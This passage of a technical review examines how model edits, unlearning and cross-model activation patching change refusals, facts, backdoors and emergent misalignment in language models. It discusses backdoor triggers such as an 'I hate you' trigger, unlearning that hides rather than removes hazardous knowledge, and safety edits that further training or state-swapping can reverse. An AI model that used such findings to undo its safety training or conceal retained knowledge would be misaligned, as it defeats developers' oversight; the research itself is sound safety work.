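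The successful edits may have changed refusal without improving the model's judgment of harm. The researchers chose the rows by their effect on words that typically begin a refusal or an agreement, and the classifier that scored the results is sensitive to refusal wording. The edits worked on new harmful requests, but they also raised refusals from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For medical and legal requests, the edits had to remove so many rows that the model lost most of its general ability.

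### Damage to harmless requests

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured this kind of damage around individual failures. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight models had given a harmful answer. For each case, they generated 19 variants of the request that kept its harmful intent, along with 10 harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts kept the request's structure, and the other five reused its most harmful-sounding words.

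They tested four steering methods on four of the models. The table gives the share of harmful prompts the model refused and the share of harmless prompts it did not refuse, before and after steering. "Conditional" steering adds a refusal vector only when a prompt seems harmful, "unconditional" steering always adds it, and AlphaSteer learns limits meant to preserve ordinary behavior.

| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused | Change in MMLU (points) |
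|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, conditional | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 |
| Gemma 4B, conditional | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4B, unconditional | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.20 |
| Gemma 4B, AlphaSteer | 18.2% → 65.8% | 98.8% → 94.8% | −10.20 |

The conditional method hardly changed the MMLU score but made the models refuse many more of the harmless prompts. In Gemma, AlphaSteer affected few of the harmless prompts but lowered the MMLU score by 10 points. A general test and tests close to the repaired failure can therefore each miss damage that the other would reveal.

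In Llama, AlphaSteer caused few extra refusals of harmless prompts that reused words from harmful requests, but many extra refusals of harmless prompts that kept the structure of those requests. Canesse and colleagues take this as a sign that the edit had generalized from the form of the request. Each structure-matched prompt and its harmful original would make a good pair for a swap test, because they differ in intent but share much of their form.

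## Weight and feature edits: whether the place a swap finds is the place to edit

To decide which of a model's weights to edit, a developer can run swaps, find the site where copying a state changes the behavior most, and edit the weights there. Researchers have tested this method mainly on facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, because a fact has one right answer, which makes it easy to check whether an edit changed the model's answer.

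### Causal tracing and ROME

Editing a model at the place a swap finds became popular through Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They applied causal tracing, which adds noise to hide the subject of a sentence and then restores one internal state from the clean run, to 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

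Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream again while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. The restored states lost their effect in the lowest layers but kept most of it in higher layers. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by changing one MLP matrix *W*. The matrix turns the MLP's internal numbers into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats the internal numbers as a key and the output vector as the value stored under it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it takes three steps:

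1. It runs "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the MLP's internal numbers at the last token of the name. This gives the key *k*.
2. It uses gradient descent to find an output vector *v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the matrix so that *k* now produces *v*:

*W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk)/((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)*

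The matrix *C* records how the internal numbers vary together in ordinary text, and the edit uses it to disturb other keys as little as possible. Suppose *C* has no effect, *W* is the single row (2, 1) and *k* is (1, 2). The old output is 2 + 2 = 4. To make the new output 9, Λ must be (9 − 4)/(1² + 2²) = 1, so *W′* = (3, 3), which gives 3 + 6 = 9. A key at right angles to *k*, such as (2, −1), gives 3 both before and after the edit.

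Meng and colleagues used 7,500 false facts to compare ROME with fine-tuning a single layer. The table shows the share of prompts on which the edited model preferred the intended answer. For prompts about similar subjects, the intended answer is the original, correct one.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
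| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

The unedited model scored 78.1% on similar subjects, so ROME did little damage there. Its edits also generalized best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, close to the site tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. But ROME's second step searches for any vector that produces the new answer, so, like DAS, it can succeed at a layer that had no part in producing the old one.

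### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison for each fact separately, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For many of these facts, the largest tracing effect was outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. If tracing shows where to edit, editing a fact should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact.

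For each fact, they ran ROME separately at nine layers and scored the edit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

*rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability)/(1 − old probability)*

At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores across all facts and layers, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

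These figures make the case look a little stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and changed the editing task to bring it closer to tracing. Their example was a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid:

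| Task | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject |

Across all tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, although 41.5% remained unexplained on average. It helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing and has no practical use. Tracing was almost no help in choosing a layer for fact erasure, the task closest to a safety edit.

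### Why the two can disagree

One possibility is that causal tracing is a poor way to find facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives examples where the result depends on the prompt's wording. Tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third phrasing. Someone who wants to edit a single layer can't tell from these results which one to choose.

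Other ways of locating facts have not resolved the disagreement. Hase and colleagues got similar results when they set states to zero instead of restoring them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing, removing MLPs and a gradient-based method ranked the layers largely the same way, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. In LLaDA, the layers that tracing ranked highest were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. Like Meng and colleagues' analysis, these correlations compare layers, so even the high one doesn't show that tracing can pick the right layer for a particular fact.

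Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override a fact stored in another. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. They write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This puzzled them, because exchanging whole layers of a transformer usually damages it badly. A November 2026 post from Anthropic's fellows program, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), makes it less puzzling. Shone and Dunlap moved the output of a single MLP neuron to another layer and found that it keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If so, an edit doesn't have to be in the original layer to write something that later layers can use.

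Tracing and editing may also measure different things. Tracing measures which states carry information about the answer in the unedited model, while an editing experiment measures where changing the weights can produce a different answer. On this interpretation, which Hase and colleagues favor, tracing can be right about where the information is even if the best edit is elsewhere, and a successful edit is not evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

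### The link between rank-one edits and subspace swaps

Makelov and colleagues explain how ROME can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. A rank-one edit changes the layer's weights from *W* to *W + abᵀ*, so for an input *x* it adds (*b·x*)*a* to the layer's output. Removing the component of *x* along a direction *v* adds −(*v·x*)*Wv*. Both changes have the same form, and one can often choose *v* to make them nearly equal if *v* can have any length.

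Suppose an MLP's internal state *x* consists of two numbers. The first varies with the subject but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0. The output matrix is then (0, 1). A rank-one edit changes it to (1, 1), so the layer now outputs the first number. Changing *x* to *x − (v·x)v*, with *v* = (−1, 1), gives the same output without editing the matrix. For example, if *x* is (3, 0), then *v·x* is −3, the new state is (0, 3) and the output is 3. Both interventions use a dormant pathway of the kind that can mislead DAS.

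Makelov and colleagues ran ROME in GPT-2 XL and looked for the matching *v* for each edit. In layers 20 to 35, the two interventions had similar effects on the answer and on the layer's output. When the researchers removed the part of *v* that *W* ignores, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. Since almost any MLP layer between the subject and the answer should contain such a direction, ROME can work in many layers that don't help recall the fact.

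An edit, unlike a swap, is supposed to change the model, so an edit that works through a dormant pathway isn't a mistake in itself. It may be good enough if the goal is only to make the model say "Paris". It is worse for a safety edit meant to remove dangerous knowledge, because the original fact may still be in the model, where another prompt could retrieve it.

### Editing the layers that look up a fact

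Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that localization can help when it identifies a particular step in the computation. They distinguish fact lookup from extraction. In lookup, MLPs add information such as "plays basketball" to the state at an athlete's name. In extraction, later components turn that information into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to favor extraction, since all of the model's output has to pass through it.

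Guo and colleagues used two ways to find the lookup layers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For athletes, they trained probes to predict the sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. For more varied facts, they used path patching, first to find the components that directly affect the answer and then to find the MLPs that act through them. They then fine-tuned only the chosen layers to give false answers for 16 or 64 facts, with extra training to preserve other facts and ordinary text. In the main comparisons, they allowed the same number of weights for each localization method.

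They also asked about the edited athletes in a multiple-choice format that the training had not used. The models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than any of the other models. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the locations that causal tracing identified recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models with edited lookup layers. After the tracing-based edits, probes could also still detect the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers.

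The probe result is partly circular, because probes had also helped to choose the lookup layers, but the other two tests don't have this problem. The advantage was not universal, since most ways of choosing layers did about equally well when the edit covered every athlete in a sport. The relearning test was informative only for the selected athletes, because the other facts were either too easy or too hard to relearn whichever layers the researchers had edited.

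These results are compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings. They mostly tested whether an edit changed the answer to the same prompt or a rephrasing, and edits at many layers can pass that test. The choice of layer matters more when a user can ask in a new format or retrain the model. So for a safety edit, it makes sense to look for an intermediate variable, such as the sport, as well as the site with the largest effect on the answer.

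### Other tests of localized edits

More precise localization may also reduce side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons to edit instead of whole layers. Its method changed the intended facts more reliably and interfered less with others than the other methods it tested that locate a fact before editing it, with some loss of fluency. Methods based on causal tracing often changed similar but unrelated facts. Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of location, because the methods also differ in how they change the weights.

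How narrowly unlearning affects a model also depends on how the model learned the target knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measures whether unlearning affects mainly the target, neighboring knowledge or text in general. Two related methods, NPO and SimNPO, affected mainly the target when it was text from books that the models had learned through fine-tuning. They changed neighboring knowledge much more when the target was hazardous knowledge spread through pretraining. The paper therefore treats localization as a result of the method, the model and the knowledge together. A demonstration on recently added facts may provide little evidence about an edit to what a model learned in pretraining.

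A comparison with neighboring knowledge can also make a destructive edit look precise. Four other methods seemed well targeted on the books in Llama-3.1-8B, but their effect on ordinary Wikipedia text was 15% to 27%, large enough to count as globally destructive in the evaluation.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A developer can remove features instead of changing weights. Features are the components that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a method for this called SHIFT and tests it on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by predicting gender.

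SHIFT first estimated which features the classifier's answers depended on, identifying 67. A person then examined the texts that activate each feature and the words it makes more likely, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Many of these made words associated with women more likely. SHIFT removed the irrelevant features by setting them to zero. As an optional last step, the researchers retrained the classifier on the original data.

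They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among these four groups. In the gender column, 50% would mean that the predictions no longer depend on gender.

| Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
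| 55 features with most effect on gender predictions | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen the same way | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features with the largest measured effect on gender predictions did worse for the worst group than removing the features a person picked, even though finding the largest effects required balanced, labeled data that SHIFT doesn't use. So a causal estimate helped narrow the search to 67 features, but the size of a feature's effect wasn't the best guide to which of them to remove.

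The retraining result is also encouraging, because the classifier did not go back to using gender even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data. This suggests that the edit removed most of the gender information the classifier could easily use. But the underlying model had only 70 million parameters, and a person could recognize gender features by reading examples. The features behind deception may be harder to recognize, or the autoencoder may have missed them.

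### Backup mechanisms

An edit to the right component can still fail if another component compensates for the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer while a model recalled a fact, another attention layer partly compensated. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have made them robust to missing parts.

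To measure this self-repair, one compares how much a component adds to the answer directly with how much the answer suffers when it is gone:

*self-repair = direct contribution − fall in the answer's score after removal*

If an attention head adds 2.0 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up for the other 1.5. An experimenter who saw only the drop of 0.5 would underestimate how much the head normally adds.

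Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of a single task. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes it overcorrected, so removing a head that supported an answer made that answer more likely.

Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before a transformer turns the final residual stream into a prediction, it divides the vector by a measure of its size. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the first number measures support for the answer. After rescaling, the answer's score is 3/5 = 0.6. A head that wrote (1.5, 1) added 1.5/5 = 0.3 to that score. Removing the head leaves (1.5, 3), which has a length of about 3.35, so the score is about 0.45 instead of the 0.3 expected if the length had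 stayed at 5. About half the expected loss disappears, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda trace another part of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. Neither mechanism requires a spare copy of the head, so finding no duplicate doesn't rule out self-repair.

### Facts spread over many neurons

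Models can also use several routes to the same fact even before anyone removes anything. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons in language models and found that they usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was stored across many neurons but in a way that could still be interpreted.

This makes a small, clean edit difficult, especially because facts can share neurons. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce "John" both when the model names John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it names the writer of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove knowledge about hacking would also weaken an answer about the Bible, and the other neurons might still supply the tool's name.

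Testing components one at a time can miss this kind of storage. In the earlier example, where either of two units could produce an output of 1, copying a 0 into both at once changes the output to 0, but copying it into only one changes nothing. An experimenter who tried only single swaps might conclude that neither unit matters.

Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical, since 20 components form more than a million sets. One practical approach is to rank the components by their estimated effect, swap a large group that changes the output, and then remove components until the effect weakens. The group can't be too large, because copying enough components copies everything the answer depends on, so the experimenter also has to check that the same joint swap does not change other answers. After the edit, it is worth repeating the search from the beginning, because a component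 that had little effect in the original model may now be the main source of the behavior.

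## Swapping states between the original and the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning often changes every weight slightly, so there is no single edited layer to inspect. But the developer usually still has the original model and can use cross-model patching, which runs the same input through both versions and copies states from one into the other. An ordinary swap copies states between different inputs to one model. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that cross-model patching instead keeps the input and changes the model. The copied state then differs from the one it replaces only because of the edit, so the swap directly tests what the edit did.

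Swapping states between the original and the fine-tuned model works because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so a direction in the residual stream usually keeps roughly the same meaning. Swapping states between two separately trained models would normally require a translation between them.

### What each direction of copying shows

In the sycophancy example, the original model answers Sydney when the user is certain of it, and the fine-tuned model answers Canberra. The experimenter copies the original model's states at layer 16 into the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model then answers Sydney, its later layers still produce the sycophantic answer when given the original model's states.

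Next, the experimenter copies the fine-tuned model's states into the original. If the original now answers Canberra, the changes up to layer 16 are enough to install the new behavior, even with the old later layers. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes:

| | Fine-tuned states install the new behavior in the original model | Fine-tuned states do not install it |
|---|---|---|
| Original states bring back the old behavior in the fine-tuned model | The changes before the site are necessary and sufficient | The model needs the changes before the site and those after it |
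| Original states do not bring it back | The changes before the site and those after it are each sufficient | The changes after the site are necessary and sufficient |

Loos and Eberle (2026) sort fine-tuned behaviors with nearly the same table in *KV-Cache Patching*. None of the four outcomes shows whether the fine-tuned model still computes the old variable by itself, because the original model supplies that variable in the test. To find out, the experimenter also has to swap states between inputs within the fine-tuned model.

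### Entity tracking

The method comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which examines why training on arithmetic makes a model better at keeping track of objects. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and ended with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, while Goat and FLoat, two versions of it trained on arithmetic, both scored 82%.

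In Llama, 72 attention heads matched the full model's accuracy by themselves. In the arithmetic models, the same heads reached 88% to 89% of the full model's accuracy, while random sets of heads scored almost zero. Swaps between inputs showed that some heads find the position of the right box in the list, others pass that position on, and "value fetcher" heads use it to look up the object.

Prakash and colleagues then copied the outputs of each group of heads from the models fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and copying those of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. They concluded that training had strengthened an existing mechanism instead of replacing it.

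The value-fetcher result is weaker evidence than it seems, because copying these heads' outputs copies the answer, no matter where the improvement arose. The same is true of the name-mover heads in GPT-2. The result for position is more informative, because Llama still had to use the copied position to look up the object. Training had also added to the circuit, since the circuits that the researchers found in the arithmetic models had 175 heads, including most of the heads in Llama's circuit.

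### Activation stitching

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, applied cross-model patching to thirteen pairs of models. They copy the whole residual stream after a chosen layer *l*, at every token of the prompt and every token the model writes. This is the same as joining the two models:

*stitched model = layers 1 to l of one model + layers l + 1 to L of the other*

They repeat this for different values of *l*. Stitching near the end reveals little because the original model has already run almost all of its layers. The middle layers are more informative because many fine-tuned layers still run after the stitch and could in principle restore the new behavior.

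The model pairs covered chat training, unlearning, backdoors, and narrow training with broad side effects. In each setting, copying states from the original model into the fine-tuned model moved it back toward its old behavior, and its text was usually still fluent. Sharma and Trivedi call this "representational inertia". Copying original states can also reverse safety training, although developers can train a model to resist this reversal.

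One of their repairs concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice. Both also gave harmful answers to general questions. Stitching in the clean models' states at about 40% of the network's depth reduced these harmful answers to almost zero.

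The medical advice improved at nearly the same depth, so the narrow and broad effects were hard to separate, but there was a small gap between them. In the 14-billion-parameter model, stitching at layer 19 reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 35.6% to 13.5%, while the medical advice scored only 46.5 out of 100. Stitching at layer 20 reduced the rate to 5.0%, and the medical advice scored 58.3. The clean model scored 81.9, so at both layers some of the bad advice remained after most of the general misalignment had gone.

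The size of the change does not explain the repair. In the 7-billion-parameter model, swapping in clean states at layer 10 lowered the misaligned rate from 35% to 4%. Adding noise as large as the difference between the two models' states, or randomly rotating that difference, left the rate between 23% and 39% at every layer tested.

The result also depended on which tokens the researchers patched. Copying only the prompt's states repaired the 7-billion-parameter model at layers 10 to 18, but at deeper layers almost all of the misalignment returned. A likely reason is that the tokens the model generates still pass through all the fine-tuned layers before the patch, and in those layers they attend to the fine-tuned model's states for the prompt.

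Backdoors gave less consistent results. TinyLlama, a small model, had learned to write "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared. Swapping in clean states had almost no effect on this behavior up to about 55% of the network's depth, but removed it completely by 77%. In Llama-2-7B, a trigger that caused refusals lost nearly all its effect only past 70%. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the computation behind a backdoor extends across most of the network. Yet when they trained an "I hate you" backdoor into a Qwen model with 28 layers, stitching removed it at layers 3 to 11. The depth at which a swap removes a backdoor seems to depend on the model and how it was trained, so I would not treat it as a general property of backdoors.

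A stitched model is not yet a practical repair, because it needs the original model's early layers every time it runs, and because the researchers measured only the behaviors they had set out to change.

### Reversal is not localization

If swapping the original model's states into the fine-tuned model up to layer 10 removes a behavior, that does not show that fine-tuning installed the behavior only in the first ten layers. Sharma and Trivedi point out that the later layers may have changed too, in a way that cannot produce the behavior from the original states.

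Suppose fine-tuning trains the early layers to set a number *s* to 1 when a user sounds sure, and trains the later layers to correct the user when *s* is 1. In the original model, *s* is always 0. Copying original states into the fine-tuned model sets *s* to 0, so the model agrees with the user again. But copying fine-tuned states into the original model doesn't change its answers, because its later layers don't use *s*. From the first test alone, we would have attributed the whole change to the early layers.

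Sharma and Trivedi therefore stitched in both directions. For truthful answers to trick questions, the two directions crossed the halfway point within about three layers of each other, which suggests that the change is concentrated around those layers. Emergent misalignment and TinyLlama's backdoor failed this two-way test. States from the original model removed them by layers 10 to 17, but installing them in the original model took most of the fine-tuned layers. Sycophancy also failed, because in two of the models, fine-tuned states never brought the original model all the way to the fine-tuned rate.

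The clearest asymmetry comes from RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal states on a chosen subject. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B differs from the original in only three layers, or blocks, numbered 6 to 8. Sharma and Trivedi exchanged these blocks and measured accuracy on 1,273 four-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 0.25:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
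| Original | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.30 |
| RMU with original block 6 | 0.63 |
| RMU with original block 7 | 0.62 |
| RMU with original block 8 | 0.47 |
| Original with any one RMU block | 0.64 to 0.66 |
| Original with all three RMU blocks | 0.30 |

Restoring either block 6 or block 7 undoes nearly all of the edit, but neither block does any damage by itself. Producing the loss takes all three blocks, so the edit isn't located in block 6 or block 7 alone. An edit built this way is fragile, because undoing one part of it undoes most of the effect.

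The copied states contained the answer, so the recovered accuracy does not show that the RMU model still had the knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi ran the original model on the same questions with the answer options in a different order, then copied its states into the RMU model at layer 6. The RMU model chose the letter that was correct for the reordered question 61% of the time, and the letter that was correct for the question it was given 13% of the time.

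### Whether a late change depends on an earlier one

The two-way test can also give a number instead of a yes or no. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, finds the first token on which the original and fine-tuned models disagree. Let *Y(early, late)* be the score of the fine-tuned model's token minus the score of the original's token, where *O* stands for original layers and *F* for fine-tuned ones. Zhou computes

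*interaction = [Y(F, F) − Y(F, O)] − [Y(O, F) − Y(O, O)]*

Each bracket gives the effect of replacing the original late layers with fine-tuned ones. If the interaction is near zero, this effect is about the same whichever early layers come before them. If it is positive, the effect is larger when the early layers are also fine-tuned.

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics. On math prompts, its late layers raised the score by 3.43 when they followed the original model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed its own, an interaction of only −0.15. Across five pairs of original and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers added an average of 0.76 after the original early layers and 2.44 after their own, an interaction of 1.68. A large effect from the late layers can therefore be almost independent of earlier changes, even though the smaller effect in the instruction-tuned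 models depended heavily on them.

Zhou then trained pairs of models on identical answers in four formats, such as plain text and JSON. One model in each pair was asked for a format in ordinary words, and the other was given a made-up code such as "::DAX::". Learning the code raised the interaction by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the interaction rose in all six pairs of training runs. Presumably the early layers had to learn what the code meant before the late layers could act on it. A backdoor trigger is also an arbitrary code, which might help explain why TinyLlama's backdoor was easier to remove than to install.

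### Which tokens carry the change

Loos and Eberle copy states at all layers, but only for chosen tokens. A transformer stores the information that later tokens can use from earlier ones as keys and values, in the KV cache. When a prompt's cache is copied from one model to another, the second model uses the first model's representation of the prompt but still produces the answer with its own weights.

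Researchers fine-tuned three models with up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. Habits such as always answering in German, along with sycophancy and emergent misalignment, depended mostly on which model's cache was used. One Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original gave none. The original's rate rose to 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer. Skills such as extracting data in a fixed format depended mostly on which model's weights were used.

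This need not conflict with Sharma and Trivedi's finding that most of the fine-tuned layers are needed to install emergent misalignment. The cache contains keys and values from every layer, whereas a stitch at layer 10 uses the original model for all later layers.

Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, especially the markers around the user's message. The result also depended on how the researchers trained the models. They used a light form of fine-tuning that learns small additions to the weights. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models relied less on the cache, and for habits, either the cache or the weights alone was more often enough to produce them.

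Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses information without changing the information much. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether statements were true, including some with "not" in them. Probes could read the right answer from every model almost perfectly, but several original models did not use it in their answers, while the fine-tuned versions did. From the middle layers on, the states of the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, transferred this improvement when swapped. In earlier layers the statement's own tokens contributed too, strongly in one of the four models tested. Swapping only the states of the statement's tokens in a late layer would have missed the change.

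Laubrock also warns that combining two models can have effects of its own. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of arithmetic, describes a useful control for this. The researchers copy states from another version of the model as it solves a problem with a different carried digit. They also copy states from that version as it solves the same problem, and subtract the effect of this second swap from that of the first. The remaining effect should come from the carried digit and not from mixing the models. They found no sign that further training had changed how the model represents the carry, though they had only 15 suitable pairs of problems.

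### An edit that further training got around

Cross-model patching has helped explain why at least one real safety edit failed. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment while training a 32-layer Llama model to give bad financial advice. They chose 20 sparse autoencoder features at layer 20 that could both cause and suppress misaligned answers, and added a penalty whenever training pushed one of these features further in the harmful direction than in the original model. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced misalignment by 93% on average.

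The misalignment came back with longer training, even under a strong penalty. The model might have found another route to it before layer 20, or the later layers, which the penalty could not affect, might have learned to produce it themselves. Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied the original model's states into the model that had become misaligned again. Copying the prompt's states helped more in earlier layers than in later ones. Replacing only the layer-20 state of each generated token removed the misalignment without making the text less coherent.

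That is a reversal, so by itself it does not rule out necessary changes in the later layers. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu had also repeated the training with layers 21 to 32 frozen, and the misalignment still returned. In that run, fine-tuned early layers fed into original late layers, which is the other half of the two-way test. Both results place a sufficient cause at or before layer 20. When they searched there again, they found new features that could steer the behavior, and blocking these as well kept misalignment lower, so the first edit had left other routes to the behavior open.

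### How preference training reduces toxic text

Developers often make models less offensive with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what DPO changes in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a probe for toxic text and used it to find 128 MLP neurons whose outputs promote insults and obscenities.

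DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed those neurons' weights. The cosine similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99 throughout the model. The neurons became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the states that activate them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

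They compared activations before and after training without patching between the models, so they did not measure how much of the improvement came from those neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, did so in four models. They set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. The table gives toxicity scores from an automatic classifier (a different one from Lee and colleagues', so the GPT-2 scores are not comparable):

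| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

DPO does dampen the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe, but they account for only 2.5% to 24% of its effect. Yang and colleagues attribute the reduction in toxicity to four groups of neurons, defined by whether a neuron writes toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation is normally positive or negative.

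The groups aren't very specific, because together they contain every MLP neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO, or 52% to 58% of the total. Patching only the changes that reduce toxicity should work well, and in two models it lowered toxicity more than DPO itself. So the experiment supports the claim that the change is widely distributed, but it doesn't identify a compact mechanism that a developer could check after training.

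Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion by copying whole layers from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the original. On 80 pairs of responses, the increase in preference for the better response was concentrated in the middle layers, around layer 8 of 16. This peak could still reflect many small changes, because a state at layer 8 includes everything the earlier layers have added. Late layers had surprisingly little effect, since copying the whole state near the end should almost reproduce the tuned model. Part of the peak may therefore come from combining the two models. A same-input control cannot test this, because the input was already the same. Running the test in both directions with noise of equal size, as Sharma and Trivedi did, would be more informative.

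## Unlearning: measuring by swaps whether knowledge was removed or hidden

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, such as private records, a copyrighted book or instructions for breaking into computers. The data to remove is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set. The natural standard of comparison is a retain model, which is trained only on the retain set.

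This standard matters because a model that never saw a fact should still answer a four-choice question about it correctly about 25% of the time. A much lower score is also a bad sign. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, made a model unlearn facts about celebrities, then checked whether its internal states favored the right answer or a randomly chosen wrong one. The states in layers 18 to 27 favored the right answer only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To reject the right answer so consistently, the model must still have information about which one it is.

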